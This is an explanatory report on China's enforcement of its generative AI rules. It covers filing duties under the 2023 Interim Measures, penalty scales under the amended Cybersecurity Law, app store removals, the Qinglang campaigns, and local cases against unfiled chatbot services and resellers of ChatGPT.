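# How China enforces its generative AI rules: penalties, app removals and the Qinglang campaigns

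## The filing duty and the laws that supply the penalties

China regulates chatbots, image generators and other public generative AI products mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Measures), which seven national bodies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which shares its staff with the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. According to AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that builds a model and uses it only in-house.

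The duty to file is narrower, because Article 17 applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures do not define. A chatbot that anyone can question about the news is clearly covered, but it is less clear whether a tool that removes the background from product photographs is.

Filing (*bei'an*) is the procedure a provider completes for its own model before offering it to the public. A company whose application only calls a model that somebody else has already filed goes through a lighter procedure, registration (*dengji*). Either way, the company applies through its provincial or municipal cyberspace administration. The national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes filings and the local offices carry out registrations, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice dated 20 November.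 Once a product is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. An inspector can therefore spot a service that has probably skipped the required procedure without examining the model.

Local offices also handle most individual enforcement cases. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes national cases, instructs local offices to act against particular companies and runs time-limited drives known as Qinglang campaigns. Other ministries keep their own powers over the same companies. The CAC's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026), a draft revision of the general rules for online services, assigns content enforcement to the CAC, market access to the telecommunications authority, and public order and cybercrime to the police. Public comment on the draft closed on 2 August 2026.

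### How many services have filed

The CAC publishes running totals of filings and registrations, which have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 446 new filings and 330 new registrations during 2025, which implies totals of 302 and 105 at the end of 2024. Later figures come from the CAC's own notice, the law firm Bird & Bird's newsletter *China TMT*, and the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

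| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 (implied) | 105 (implied) | MLex |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 | Bird & Bird |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Registration has grown faster than filing. In September and October 2025, the CAC completed 73 filings and local offices completed 35 registrations. In the same months of 2026, they completed 133 and 224, respectively. Most newcomers now build on someone else's model, and local offices handle their paperwork.

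These totals count only completed procedures. They leave out refusals, pending applications and services that never applied, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate from them. The February 2026 totals exactly equal the December totals plus the new entries, so the totals do not seem to fall when a product closes.

### Article 21, step by step

Article 21 is the only article in the Measures on penalties for providers, and it mostly refers to other laws. A regulator dealing with a breach first looks to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. It may also use "other such laws and administrative regulations". If one of them penalises the conduct, that penalty applies.

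Where other laws set no penalty, the regulator applies the sanctions in Article 21 of the Measures, which are a warning, public criticism, or an order to correct the fault by a deadline. If the provider refuses to correct it or the circumstances are serious, the regulator must order the provider to suspend the service. A local office usually begins with an order to correct, but it can go straight to suspension in a serious case, and the Measures do not define "serious". Conduct that also breaches public security rules or the criminal law goes to the police and the courts.

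None of the fallback sanctions is a fine, although the CAC's draft of April 2023, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, provided for one of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refused to correct a breach or the circumstances were grave. The draft also let regulators terminate a service, not just suspend it. The drafters removed both powers before July. The accounting firm PwC, in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), read the change as a preference for guiding companies to correct themselves first, to balance regulation against the industry's growth. That reading fits the rest of the revision, which also took in-house research and development out of the scope of the rules.

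### What the statutes punish

The Personal Information Protection Law carries the heaviest fines of the statutes named in Article 21. The law firm White & Case puts the maximum at 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual revenue, and regulators can also shut the business down. A chatbot operator can be penalized under this law for, for example, unlawfully keeping conversations that identify the user, which Article 11 of the Measures also forbids. The Data Security Law covers data more broadly, not only personal data, and applies when a company fails to protect the data it holds.

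The Cybersecurity Law matters most for content. The legislature amended it in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the changes in full. Two articles are relevant to an AI company: Article 61 covers failures to protect network security, such as having no emergency plan, and Article 69 covers failures to stop, remove, record and report prohibited content. The amounts below apply to an ordinary company.

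| Stage | Article 61: network security | Article 69: prohibited content |
|---|---|---|
| First response | Warning and order to correct; optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan | Warning, public criticism and order to correct; optional fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Company refuses to correct | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (also if the failure endangers cybersecurity) | 500,000 to 2 million yuan (also in serious circumstances); possible suspension or closure |
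| Severe consequences | 500,000 to 2 million yuan | No separate stage |
| Particularly severe consequences | 2 million to 10 million yuan | 2 million to 10 million yuan, with suspension, closure or loss of licence |

When penalties go beyond the first response, regulators also fine managers and other staff directly responsible, up to 1 million yuan at the highest level. Regulators can apply the same Article 69 scale of penalties to app stores that neglect their security duties.

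The amendments sharply raised the maximum fines. Before 2026, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026), an ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties could be fined at most 100,000 yuan, and an operator of critical information infrastructure (systems the state treats as vital) at most 1 million. The maximums are now 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) for an ordinary operator in a case such as a large data leak, and 10 million for an infrastructure operator. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026), also expects only infrastructure operators to face the 10-million-yuan fines in practice.

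That forecast may be too optimistic for a chatbot company. It relies on Article 61, in which the legislature gave the loss of critical infrastructure's main functions as an example of a "particularly severe" consequence. Article 69 neither gives an example nor defines the term, as Latham & Watkins' own table notes. Its wording does not exclude an ordinary company with a serious content failure from the top band.

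The amendments also put artificial intelligence into the Cybersecurity Law for the first time. The law's new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, computing power and training data, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives companies no specific duty and does not mention filing. The amendments also let authorities pursue foreign parties for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas previously they could do so only for harm to critical infrastructure. Article 20 of the Measures sets out a separate procedure for services offered from abroad that break Chinese rules. The CAC notifies other agencies, which block the service or deal with it by other technical means.

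### How officials choose within the range

Penalties range from a warning to a fine of 10 million yuan, which leaves local officials a great deal of choice. The CAC has tried to narrow that choice with rules on penalty discretion, which it issued on 26 June 2025 and which took effect on 1 August. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) lists five levels: no penalty, reduced, mitigated, ordinary and aggravated. In Chinese administrative law, a reduced penalty is below the statutory minimum, while a mitigated one is near the bottom of the statutory range.

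Officials choose the penalty level based on the nature of the breach, its consequences, the company's fault and the social impact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted regulations* (2025). A minor first offence or voluntary cooperation lowers the penalty, and a repeat offence raises it. The news site Huanqiu adds that officials must impose heavier penalties where a breach seriously endangers the security of online content, networks or data, or seriously violates the rules protecting minors. Local offices may refine the benchmarks to suit regional conditions within the framework set by higher authorities, so two provinces can lawfully treat the same breach somewhat differently.

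The amended Cybersecurity Law also allows leniency. Its new Article 73 incorporates rules from the general Administrative Penalty Law that, according to Latham & Watkins, let regulators waive a fine when the breach was minor, the company corrected it promptly and no harm followed. Regulators also generally can't punish a breach they discover more than two years after it occurred.

### Whether failing to file carries a fine

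The difficult case is a company whose only fault is failing to file. Article 21 requires the regulator to apply the statutes first, so the outcome depends on whether any of them penalises that failure.

On the more natural reading, none of the laws that supply the penalties covers a missing filing, so the regulator is left with a warning, public criticism, an order to correct and, if necessary, suspension. A local office that wanted to impose a fine would probably start with Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law. Latham & Watkins count testing and risk assessment among the security duties behind that article, and Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment before filing, so an official could argue that a company which launched without that assessment neglected its duties under both. This argument looks weak because the duties behind Article 61 concern the protection of networks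 against attacks and failures, and the assessment in Article 17 appears to be a different exercise. The April 2023 draft named the rules for that assessment, and they deal with services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. Article 69 applies only where there is prohibited content, and the two data laws apply only where data has been mishandled.

Article 17 requires providers to file their *algorithms* under a separate set of rules on algorithmic recommendation, which the CAC and three other departments issued at the end of 2021. The generative AI filing that the CAC now counts in its notices is a distinct procedure. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), lists the algorithm filing under the recommendation rules and the generative AI filing or registration under the Measures. A company that has done neither may therefore be in breach of both sets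 of rules. The recommendation rules rank below the "laws and administrative regulations" that Article 21 refers to, because government departments issued them rather than the legislature or the State Council. But a local office can apply them directly, and any fine it imposed under them would not depend on Article 21. The lack of a fine in the Measures is therefore weak evidence that a company can skip filing without being fined.

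The draft revision of July 2026 would also bar anyone from running an online information service without approval from the telecommunications authority, and would forbid hosting companies to serve a site that lacks an approval number. The approval has nothing to do with the model, but an operator that failed to get it may well have skipped the generative AI filing too.

### One unfiled chatbot, two outcomes

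Suppose a start-up trains its own model and opens a general chatbot to the public without filing it. Article 17 applies because the chatbot answers questions about current affairs. The start-up would have needed only to register if it had called a filed model through an API instead. The Measures would not have applied if it had kept the chatbot for its own staff.

If the missing filing is the only fault, the local office will most likely order the start-up to correct it, perhaps with a warning. Filing takes time, so in practice the start-up complies by closing the chatbot to the public until the filing is complete. If it does so promptly, the discretion rules allow the office to impose no penalty. If it keeps the chatbot open, the office must order it to suspend the service. The April 2023 draft would also have imposed a fine of up to 100,000 yuan at that point. The final Measures contain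 no such fine, though the office could still try to impose one under the algorithm rules.

If the chatbot also produces text inciting separatism, which Article 4 prohibits, Article 14 requires the start-up to stop the output, remove it, retrain or adjust the model and report the incident. If it does none of this, Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law allows a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. If the start-up refuses to correct the fault or the circumstances are serious, the fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, and the manager responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan. The office may also close the application. Because the breach concerns the security of content, the discretion rules call for a heavier penalty if the danger was serious.

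The start-up would have a defence under Article 69 if it caught the text quickly and reported it, because that article penalises a failure to stop and remove prohibited content. It might also argue that lawmakers wrote the article for users' posts, not a machine's private answers. Article 9 of the Measures weakens that second argument by making the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Even if the company escapes Article 69, it is still exposed under Article 71, which leaves the publication of prohibited information to be punished under any other laws that penalise it.

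If the start-up designed the chatbot as a companion, it would face another set of rules, in force since July 2026. According to 解 and colleagues, these require a provider to send a safety assessment to the provincial office when it launches the service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

### CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI

Regulators often cite several of these rules at once. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against CapCut (a video editor), Maoxiang (an app for chatting with AI characters) and Dreamina AI (an image and video generator) over missing labels on AI-generated content. According to the technology news site TechNode, the CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the Measures and the labelling rules that took effect in September 2025. Article 12 of the Measures requires providers to label generated images and video.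 The labelling rules require both a visible notice and hidden metadata that identifies the provider, and the Cybersecurity Law provides the fines.

The CAC left the sanctions to local offices, which held regulatory interviews with the companies, ordered them to correct the fault and issued warnings. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) adds that the individuals responsible were "also penalized". TechNode reports stricter accountability for responsible personnel, which could mean a fine from the regulator or discipline by the employer. Neither outlet reports a fine on the companies, although higher maximum fines had come into force four months earlier. Article 21 allows warnings and orders to correct as fallback sanctions, and the Cybersecurity Law provides for them as the first response, so the local offices could have relied on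 either.

The CAC had dealt more harshly with a similar fault five months earlier. Bird & Bird reports that in November 2025 the CAC acted against a batch of apps that had failed to label AI-generated content. Its measures included removing apps from stores, as well as interviews and orders to correct.

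## Removal from app stores

On 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-style services from its App Store in mainland China. The count comes from Qimai, a firm that tracks Chinese app stores, and appears in Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. Two lawyers at Han Kun, who quote the same notice to developers without naming the store, say it removed nearly 100 apps on 31 July. The dates may differ only because of the time difference with California.

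Many of the apps, such as OpenCat, passed users' questions to ChatGPT and displayed the answers. But Apple also removed Spark, a chatbot that the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek had built on its own model. Baidu's Ernie Bot, which then required an invitation code, stayed in the store.

OpenCat's developer posted Apple's notice online. According to Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store*, Apple wrote that the app included content "illegal in China" and was associated with ChatGPT, which lacked the permits to operate there. Shen adds that Apple urged developers to comply with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, rules on AI-generated text, images, audio and video in force since January 2023. Apple also told them to get a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the telecommunications authority.

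The provisions, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and two ministries, require a provider whose service can influence opinion to file its algorithm and carry out a security assessment. They do not include the licence mentioned in Apple's notice. Apple probably meant the general telecommunications licence that many commercial online services need. A developer who relied on the notice alone could easily have got that licence without filing the algorithm.

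It is also unclear who chose the apps. Apple told developers that it was acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government" (TechNode, *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store*, 2023), but in the same notice it referred to its own review of each app. Both could be true if officials gave a general instruction and Apple decided which apps it covered. Apple was more specific when it removed WhatsApp and Threads in April 2024, saying that the CAC had ordered the removal of both apps over national security concerns (Fortune, 2024).

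### What the rules require of stores

The main duty on app stores comes from Article 13 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions; the Measures place none on them. Article 13 requires stores to review apps before listing them, manage them afterwards and respond to emergencies. A store must check whether a deep synthesis app has its security assessment and filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must promptly refuse to list it, warn the developer, suspend the service or remove the app. Article 13 does not require the store to wait for an official order, so either the store or a regulator can start a removal.

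General rules already covered both mobile apps and the services that distribute them, including stores. Linklaters' *China's new rules regulating mobile apps took effect on 1 August 2022* describes these rules as a replacement for the CAC's 2016 rules. The lawyer Zhou Junwu told Asian Legal Business that they created no new penalties and left sanctions to existing laws. The penalty article in the Deep Synthesis Provisions names providers and their technical suppliers, not stores. A store's main financial risk therefore comes from fines under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, which far exceed what a large store earns by keeping a doubtful chatbot.

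Since 1 September 2025, stores have also had to ask every developer whether an app generates content with AI. If it does, Article 7 of the labelling rules published by the Cyberspace Administration of China requires the store to check the developer's labelling material. Asking every developer can help stores identify products such as photo editors, which developers might not otherwise list as AI apps.

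MIIT runs a separate filing system for all apps. It set the filing timetable on 4 August 2023, three days after Apple's removals, according to Mondaq's *China sets filing requirements for smart phone applications*. This filing covers the app itself and does not replace the filing or registration of a generative AI service.

### What a developer must show, and how an app returns

Huawei, whose AppGallery is one of the main Android stores in China, publishes its requirements. For a generative AI app, Huawei asks for:

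- evidence of labelling, either screenshots of the labels inside the app or, if users can export files with metadata, a signed-off statement on how the app labels them;
- a screenshot showing the result of the algorithm filing;
- a security assessment report, with a screenshot showing that the authorities passed or approved it.

A developer that uses another company's technology can submit that company's algorithm filing and a cooperation agreement naming the algorithm or its registration number, but it cannot submit that company's security assessment. Huawei's guidance requires the service name in the assessment report to match the app and the organisation's name to match the developer. The developer may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. Companion apps also need the algorithm filing and assessment that the provincial cyberspace office requires for that type of service.

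The list includes the algorithm filing but not the generative AI filing or registration under the Measures. A developer could apparently supply every listed document without having completed that filing or registration, which is now enforced under Article 17. However, Huawei warns that its list is not exhaustive, and its reviewers may ask for more.

The developer of an app that Huawei removed for missing documents would have to obtain them and go through review again. If the app was built on ChatGPT, whose model has no Chinese filing, the developer would also have to switch to a filed model, sign an agreement with its provider, complete their own security assessment and register the app with the local office. Apple gave developers much less detail in 2023, advising those who wanted to return to its store to consult a professional about the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

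Spark returned far sooner than that advice suggested. TechNode reported that it was back within 12 hours, and iFlytek told investors that it had updated the app. Neither TechNode nor Shen reports what changed. A source close to the regulators had told a local outlet that the removed apps fell short on data collection and use, and would probably take a long time to return. iFlytek had its own model and could fix the fault itself, whereas OpenCat's developer could do nothing about OpenAI's lack of permits.

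Apple later needed a filing for its own AI features. Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence was among seven on-device services that the CAC announced as filed on 15 July 2026.

### From single orders to routine checks

Regulators still order individual removals when a store's checks fail. During the first phase of the 2025 Qinglang campaign, the Zhejiang office told app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not undergone a security assessment, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). The article does not name the app or give the date, and it mentions no penalty for the developer or the stores.

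The legal basis for that order was unusually clear. Article 15 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires a security assessment for tools that generate or edit faces and voices, and Article 13 requires the store to verify that assessment, so the stores should have caught the app themselves. The South China Morning Post's *Censorship sweep punishes deepfake app Reface and online school Xueersi* covers an earlier CAC order against the face-swapping app Reface, issued before either article existed.

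In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began to describe checks by app stores as part of its campaign. According to its 6 July notice, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), Huawei had added a special review of generative AI filing and labelling to its store. The review could close the gap in Huawei's published list if staff check the filing under the Measures as well as the algorithm filing, but the CAC did not explain what they check.

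On 2 September the CAC reported that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had set strict entry rules for developers and were retesting samples of apps already on sale. Its notice, reproduced in National Business Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), credits the stores with effectively blocking non-compliant apps but does not give the number blocked or retested. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) repeats the claim, also without figures.

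App stores were already rechecking apps before they began to look specifically at AI filings and labels. In 2022, Huawei reported more than a million reviews of apps seeking a listing, 300,000 rechecks and over 80,000 cases of action against non-compliant apps. Those figures cover every kind of app and fault. Rechecks matter for AI apps because a developer can pass review with a filed model and later connect the app to a different one, often without submitting a new version to the store.

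### Removal compared with a formal penalty

Removing an app is much faster than imposing a penalty. Apple took down more than a hundred apps in a day, and in 2022 Huawei finished 98 percent of its reviews within 24 hours. To impose a penalty, a regulator must open a case, collect evidence, tell the company the grounds and consider its defence. The Administrative Penalty Law normally allows 90 days for this from when the case is opened.

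Removal also takes the regulator less work, because the store's staff examine the documents and find the apps. One instruction to a handful of companies can reach most phone users in the country. The developer loses new customers immediately, although people who have already installed the app can often keep using it. A small developer might well prefer a warning, or even a modest fine, to several months outside the stores.

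A developer has more opportunity to contest a formal penalty than an app store's decision. Before a penalty is decided, the developer can present a defence, and afterwards it can ask for administrative reconsideration or sue. A store's refusal is a private company's decision. Huawei's requirements state that "the final review result shall prevail" and direct questions to customer service. If the store acted on an official order, the developer may never see the order and would struggle to challenge it. Apple's 2023 notice did not name an agency that a developer could have sued.

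Whether a measure is publicized depends more on the regulator's choice than on the type of measure. The public learned of Apple's removals from Qimai's data and developers' screenshots. When the CAC acted over missing AI labels in November 2025, it referred only to "a batch of" apps, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025). In April 2026, however, it named CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, and Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) reports no removal in that case. A large company can thus be criticized publicly and keep its app in the stores, while a small company's app can be removed without a public explanation.

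The two measures also overlap. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025) lists warnings alongside the removals of November 2025. Regulators can also reserve removal for the clearest breaches. Jiang's *Regulator takes action against apps for illegally collecting, using personal data* (2025) reports that the CAC acted against 82 apps in a personal data case in February 2025, but ordered the removal of only the four that had not published any rules on how they collected and used data.

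### What store checks miss

Regulators cannot use app store removals against services that run as websites. In November 2025 the Shanghai office could tell local stores to take down 54 apps, but it had to penalise three service sites directly after they refused to change, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025). The CAC likewise had to go to the operator of Dreamina AI, which Reuters describes as a website. The limits on hosting companies in the July 2026 draft would give regulators another way to reach such sites.

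Mini-programs are small applications that run inside a larger app such as WeChat, so users can open them without visiting the phone's app store. The 2022 app rules and MIIT's filing duty both cover them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright (2023). In practice, the company that runs the larger app has to check them. Regulators dealt with mini-programs, among other products, in the 2025 campaign, as Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, removed apps that digitally undress people in photographs.

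After the CAC announced the results of that campaign, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found a mini-program called "Many of You" still offering voice cloning and lip-synching. One user showed that it could produce a convincing fake of a passer-by from less than two minutes of material. The operator may have completed its filing, since a filed tool can also produce a harmful fake, and checking documents reveals little about how people will use an app.

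AI agents are harder still for an app store to check. Many platforms let users create chatbots with their own names, pictures and personalities, and one app may contain thousands of these agents. The store reviews the app once and never sees most of them. Regulators have therefore put pressure on the platforms. The Shanghai office's 2025 campaign led to the removal of about 2,700 non-compliant agents, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). In September 2026 the CAC publicised cases in which agents' cover pictures, profiles or conversations contained sexual material or other content harmful to minors. It partly masked the platforms' names and said that platforms that refused to fix the problems would face warnings, fines, removal or closure.

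Enforcement through app stores and Chinese platforms does not reach tools distributed from abroad. The China Media Project found Chinese-language undressing and face-swapping software on Telegram, a messaging service that China blocks. Apple had already removed Telegram from its mainland store in April 2024, according to consultants cited by Fortune, but people who could get around the block could still get the software.

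## Cases against unfiled services and resold foreign models

Chinese regulators have little power over foreign developers, but they can act against mainland businesses that sell access to those developers' models. The local office in Chongqing, a large southwestern municipality, did so in the first half of 2024.

### Chongqing's four cases in 2024

The Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio ran more than ten websites. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* reports that the Chongqing office found the studio had provided ChatGPT services "without going through a safety assessment". Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately. Tech Edition's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access on the mainland*, which covers the same case, does not mention a fine on the studio.

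The studio was apparently one of four providers in the office's half-yearly enforcement update. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* (2024) reports three penalties for illegally offering generative AI services and one for spreading illegal content, under the Measures and the Cybersecurity Law.

Tech Edition names three more operators: the AI writing site Yizigpt.com, the gaming site Kukupao.com.cn and the legal services provider Lvshifuwuwang. It classifies the cases differently from MLex, reporting that all three failed to censor illegal content from undisclosed AI services. That leaves the studio as the only operator punished for the service itself. Both accounts could be true if some of the sites had added an unfiled chatbot and also failed to check its answers. MLex's count is probably more reliable because it comes from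 a summary of the office's own update.

It is also unclear what penalties the three received. Tech Edition refers to "administrative punishment" and lists fines, business shutdowns and detention. The list seems to explain the term in general, so it is weak evidence that officials fined or detained anyone in Chongqing.

Two of the operators were a gaming site and a legal services site, not ordinary AI companies, but a site takes on a provider's duties when it opens a chatbot to the public. By then 117 generative AI products had completed filing nationally, according to Tech Edition, so the sites could have built their chatbots on a filed model.

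Tech Edition also reports two cases from Hunan province that concerned false information rather than filing. Police in Changsha detained a man for three days over a fake reward notice he had made with AI. Authorities in Leiyang punished a man for posting AI-generated false information, and also punished the website's operator.

### Why a reseller breaches the rules

A company that resells access to OpenAI's models is a provider under Article 22 of the Measures, even if it trained nothing and only passes messages along. In AGORA's English text, a provider is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, including through "programmable interfaces". The reseller therefore has a provider's duties, including the security assessment and filing, and cannot avoid them by arguing that OpenAI provides the service.

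The reseller cannot register instead, because ChatGPT's model has no Chinese filing. In theory, it could try to file the model itself, but under Article 19 inspectors can require a provider to explain the sources and types of its training data, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. A small studio in Chongqing cannot explain these things about OpenAI's model, so in practice it can comply only by switching to a Chinese one.

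Regulators might also cite Article 7, which requires providers to use foundation models with "lawful sources". This is a weaker argument, because Article 7 deals with training and the handling of training data, and a company that only relays answers does neither. The Chongqing office relied on the missing assessment, which Article 17 clearly requires.

The Measures do not ban foreign models as such, but offering one to the public breaches them. Article 21 penalises providers, not users.

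### Article 20 and OpenAI's own block

Article 20 lets the CAC have the foreign service itself blocked. Unlike Article 21, it can be used only by the national CAC, not by district offices. It also does not require a warning or a deadline for correction, and it does not provide for a fine. Because it allows "other necessary measures" without defining them, the CAC can ask for more than a block.

Article 20 lets the CAC have a foreign service blocked, but it is of little use against a reseller in Chongqing whose websites are inside the country. Local offices can close such a business by summoning the people who run the websites and ordering them to stop.

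Feng reports that on 9 July 2024 OpenAI itself began to cut off API access from "unsupported countries and territories", which included mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Chongqing cases date from the first half of that year, so the office was not acting on OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI's block is a company decision, so a customer who loses access has no penalty on their record and no Chinese authority to appeal to. The block also covers different people from the Measures. It applies in Hong Kong and Macau, where the Measures do not, and to a mainland bank that uses the interface only to translate its own documents, which the Measures allow without restriction. A website that resold another foreign developer's model to the mainland public would still be operating an unfiled service, even with the developer's permission. Similarly, the Nanchuan studio would still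 not comply with Article 17 if OpenAI lifted its block.

### Shanghai's 2025 operation

Shanghai offers the clearest example of a local office matching its response to how a company behaves. Between late April and June 2025, as part of a national campaign, it first had platforms including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD remove AI products and content that broke the rules. TechNode reports more than 820,000 posts removed and more than 1,400 accounts penalised. These totals cover all six targets, only one of which was unregistered AI services.

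On 24 November the office reported on apps and websites in a local enforcement drive, "Sword Pujiang 2025". The figures below come from Bird & Bird's summary.

| Group | Number | What the office did |
|---|---|---|
| Apps using generative AI in breach of the rules | 54 | Had local app stores remove them |
| Websites that it had earlier told to take down functions | 26 | Reinspected them to prevent a recurrence |
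| Websites that refused to correct | 3 | Opened formal cases and imposed penalties under the Measures |
| Websites with a first violation | 5 | Waived the penalty, had them take down the functions and advised them on filing |

The three websites that refused to make corrections were probably among the 26 that the office reinspected, although Bird & Bird's summary is unclear on this. If they were, adding these numbers together would count the three twice, and the other 23, almost nine in ten, had apparently done enough to avoid a penalty.

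The five websites that escaped a penalty had faults such as skipping the security assessment or offering to ghostwrite academic papers. Chongqing publicly named the Nanchuan studio for skipping the assessment, whereas the Shanghai office helped the websites file. One plausible reason is that filing advice is useful to a company with a Chinese model but nearly useless to a reseller of ChatGPT. The offices may also have different habits, since national rules leave them some discretion.

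This was the first time the Shanghai office had imposed penalties under the Measures, which had taken effect 27 months earlier. Chongqing had done so more than a year before Shanghai. Neither Bird & Bird nor MLex reports what penalties the three websites received. The most likely penalty is suspension under Article 21, because the websites had refused to correct their faults.

The 54 apps removed as "in breach of the rules" could have lacked a filing, but they could also have lacked labels, and the office had experts write a practical guide to the labelling rules during the same drive. The removals equal more than a third of the 145 generative AI services Shanghai had registered by the end of 2025, although some of the apps may have come from developers in other provinces whose products were in stores based in Shanghai.

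### The Rongchang case

In December 2025, officials in Chongqing's Rongchang district punished an AI platform for weak content controls. According to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025), the operator had not set up the required cybersecurity and content moderation systems, and the platform's chat function had generated prohibited material. MLex's summary does not name the operator.

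The officials cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Measures. They ordered the operator to fix the problems by a deadline, issued a formal warning to the staff responsible, and told the company to improve its safeguards and oversight. MLex does not mention a fine or a suspension.

Filing would not have protected the operator, because the duty to stop illegal output lasts as long as the service is open. A company can pass the assessment, appear on the filed list and then let its moderation lapse. The operator did benefit from the timing. MLex reported the case on 17 December, two weeks before the higher fines in the amended Cybersecurity Law took effect.

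### Fines for imitating ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The only exact fines in this group of cases came from a different regulator and were for unfair competition. On 6 February 2026 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, published five such cases involving AI. National Law Review's *China's State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026) translates them in full. Three concern companies that exploited the name of a well-known model.

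Officials in Shanghai's Xuhui district fined Shanghai Shangyun Network Technology 62,692.70 yuan. (National Law Review translates the company's name as "Entropy Cloud".) Shangyun sold memberships and ran a WeChat account called "ChatGPT Online", which had a profile picture much like OpenAI's logo and described itself as the "Chinese version of ChatGPT". The service did use OpenAI's model, but officials objected that customers would mistake it for ChatGPT itself. They applied the catch-all clause on commercial confusion in Article 6 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

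The other two companies imitated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Officials in Hangzhou fined Boheng Culture Media 30,000 yuan for a website that copied the look of DeepSeek's and persuaded visitors to pay for a "DeepSeek Local Deployment Tool". Officials in Beijing fined Aolande Information Technology 5,000 yuan for using paid search placement to promote a tool under the same name. Here the regulator relied on another clause of Article 6 and on its rules against unfair competition online.

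The law firm Kangxin Partners' *Riding the Coattails of ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the Shangyun fine to how the company promoted its resold ChatGPT service, not to its use of OpenAI's interface. It places the conduct between 5 December 2022 and 6 February 2023, six months before the Measures took effect, so Shangyun could not have breached their filing requirement.

Kangxin Partners suggests that developers display a prominent notice stating that their product uses OpenAI's official interface and is not an OpenAI product. That would answer the charge of confusion, but on a public chatbot the same notice would show an inspector enforcing the Measures that the service runs on an unfiled foreign model.

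### Whether enforcement is lenient by design

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies how China regulates technology companies, argues that the leniency is strategic. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2024, Zhang says that China's recent AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to industry that the state wants growth. In Zhang's view, leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, but regulators may also fall behind and fail to prevent serious accidents.

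The text of the Measures supports at least the first part. Article 3, in AGORA's translation, commits the state to "tolerant and cautious" management of generative AI, graded by category. The drafters also removed the fine in the April 2023 version. Shanghai's treatment of first violations fits this approach.

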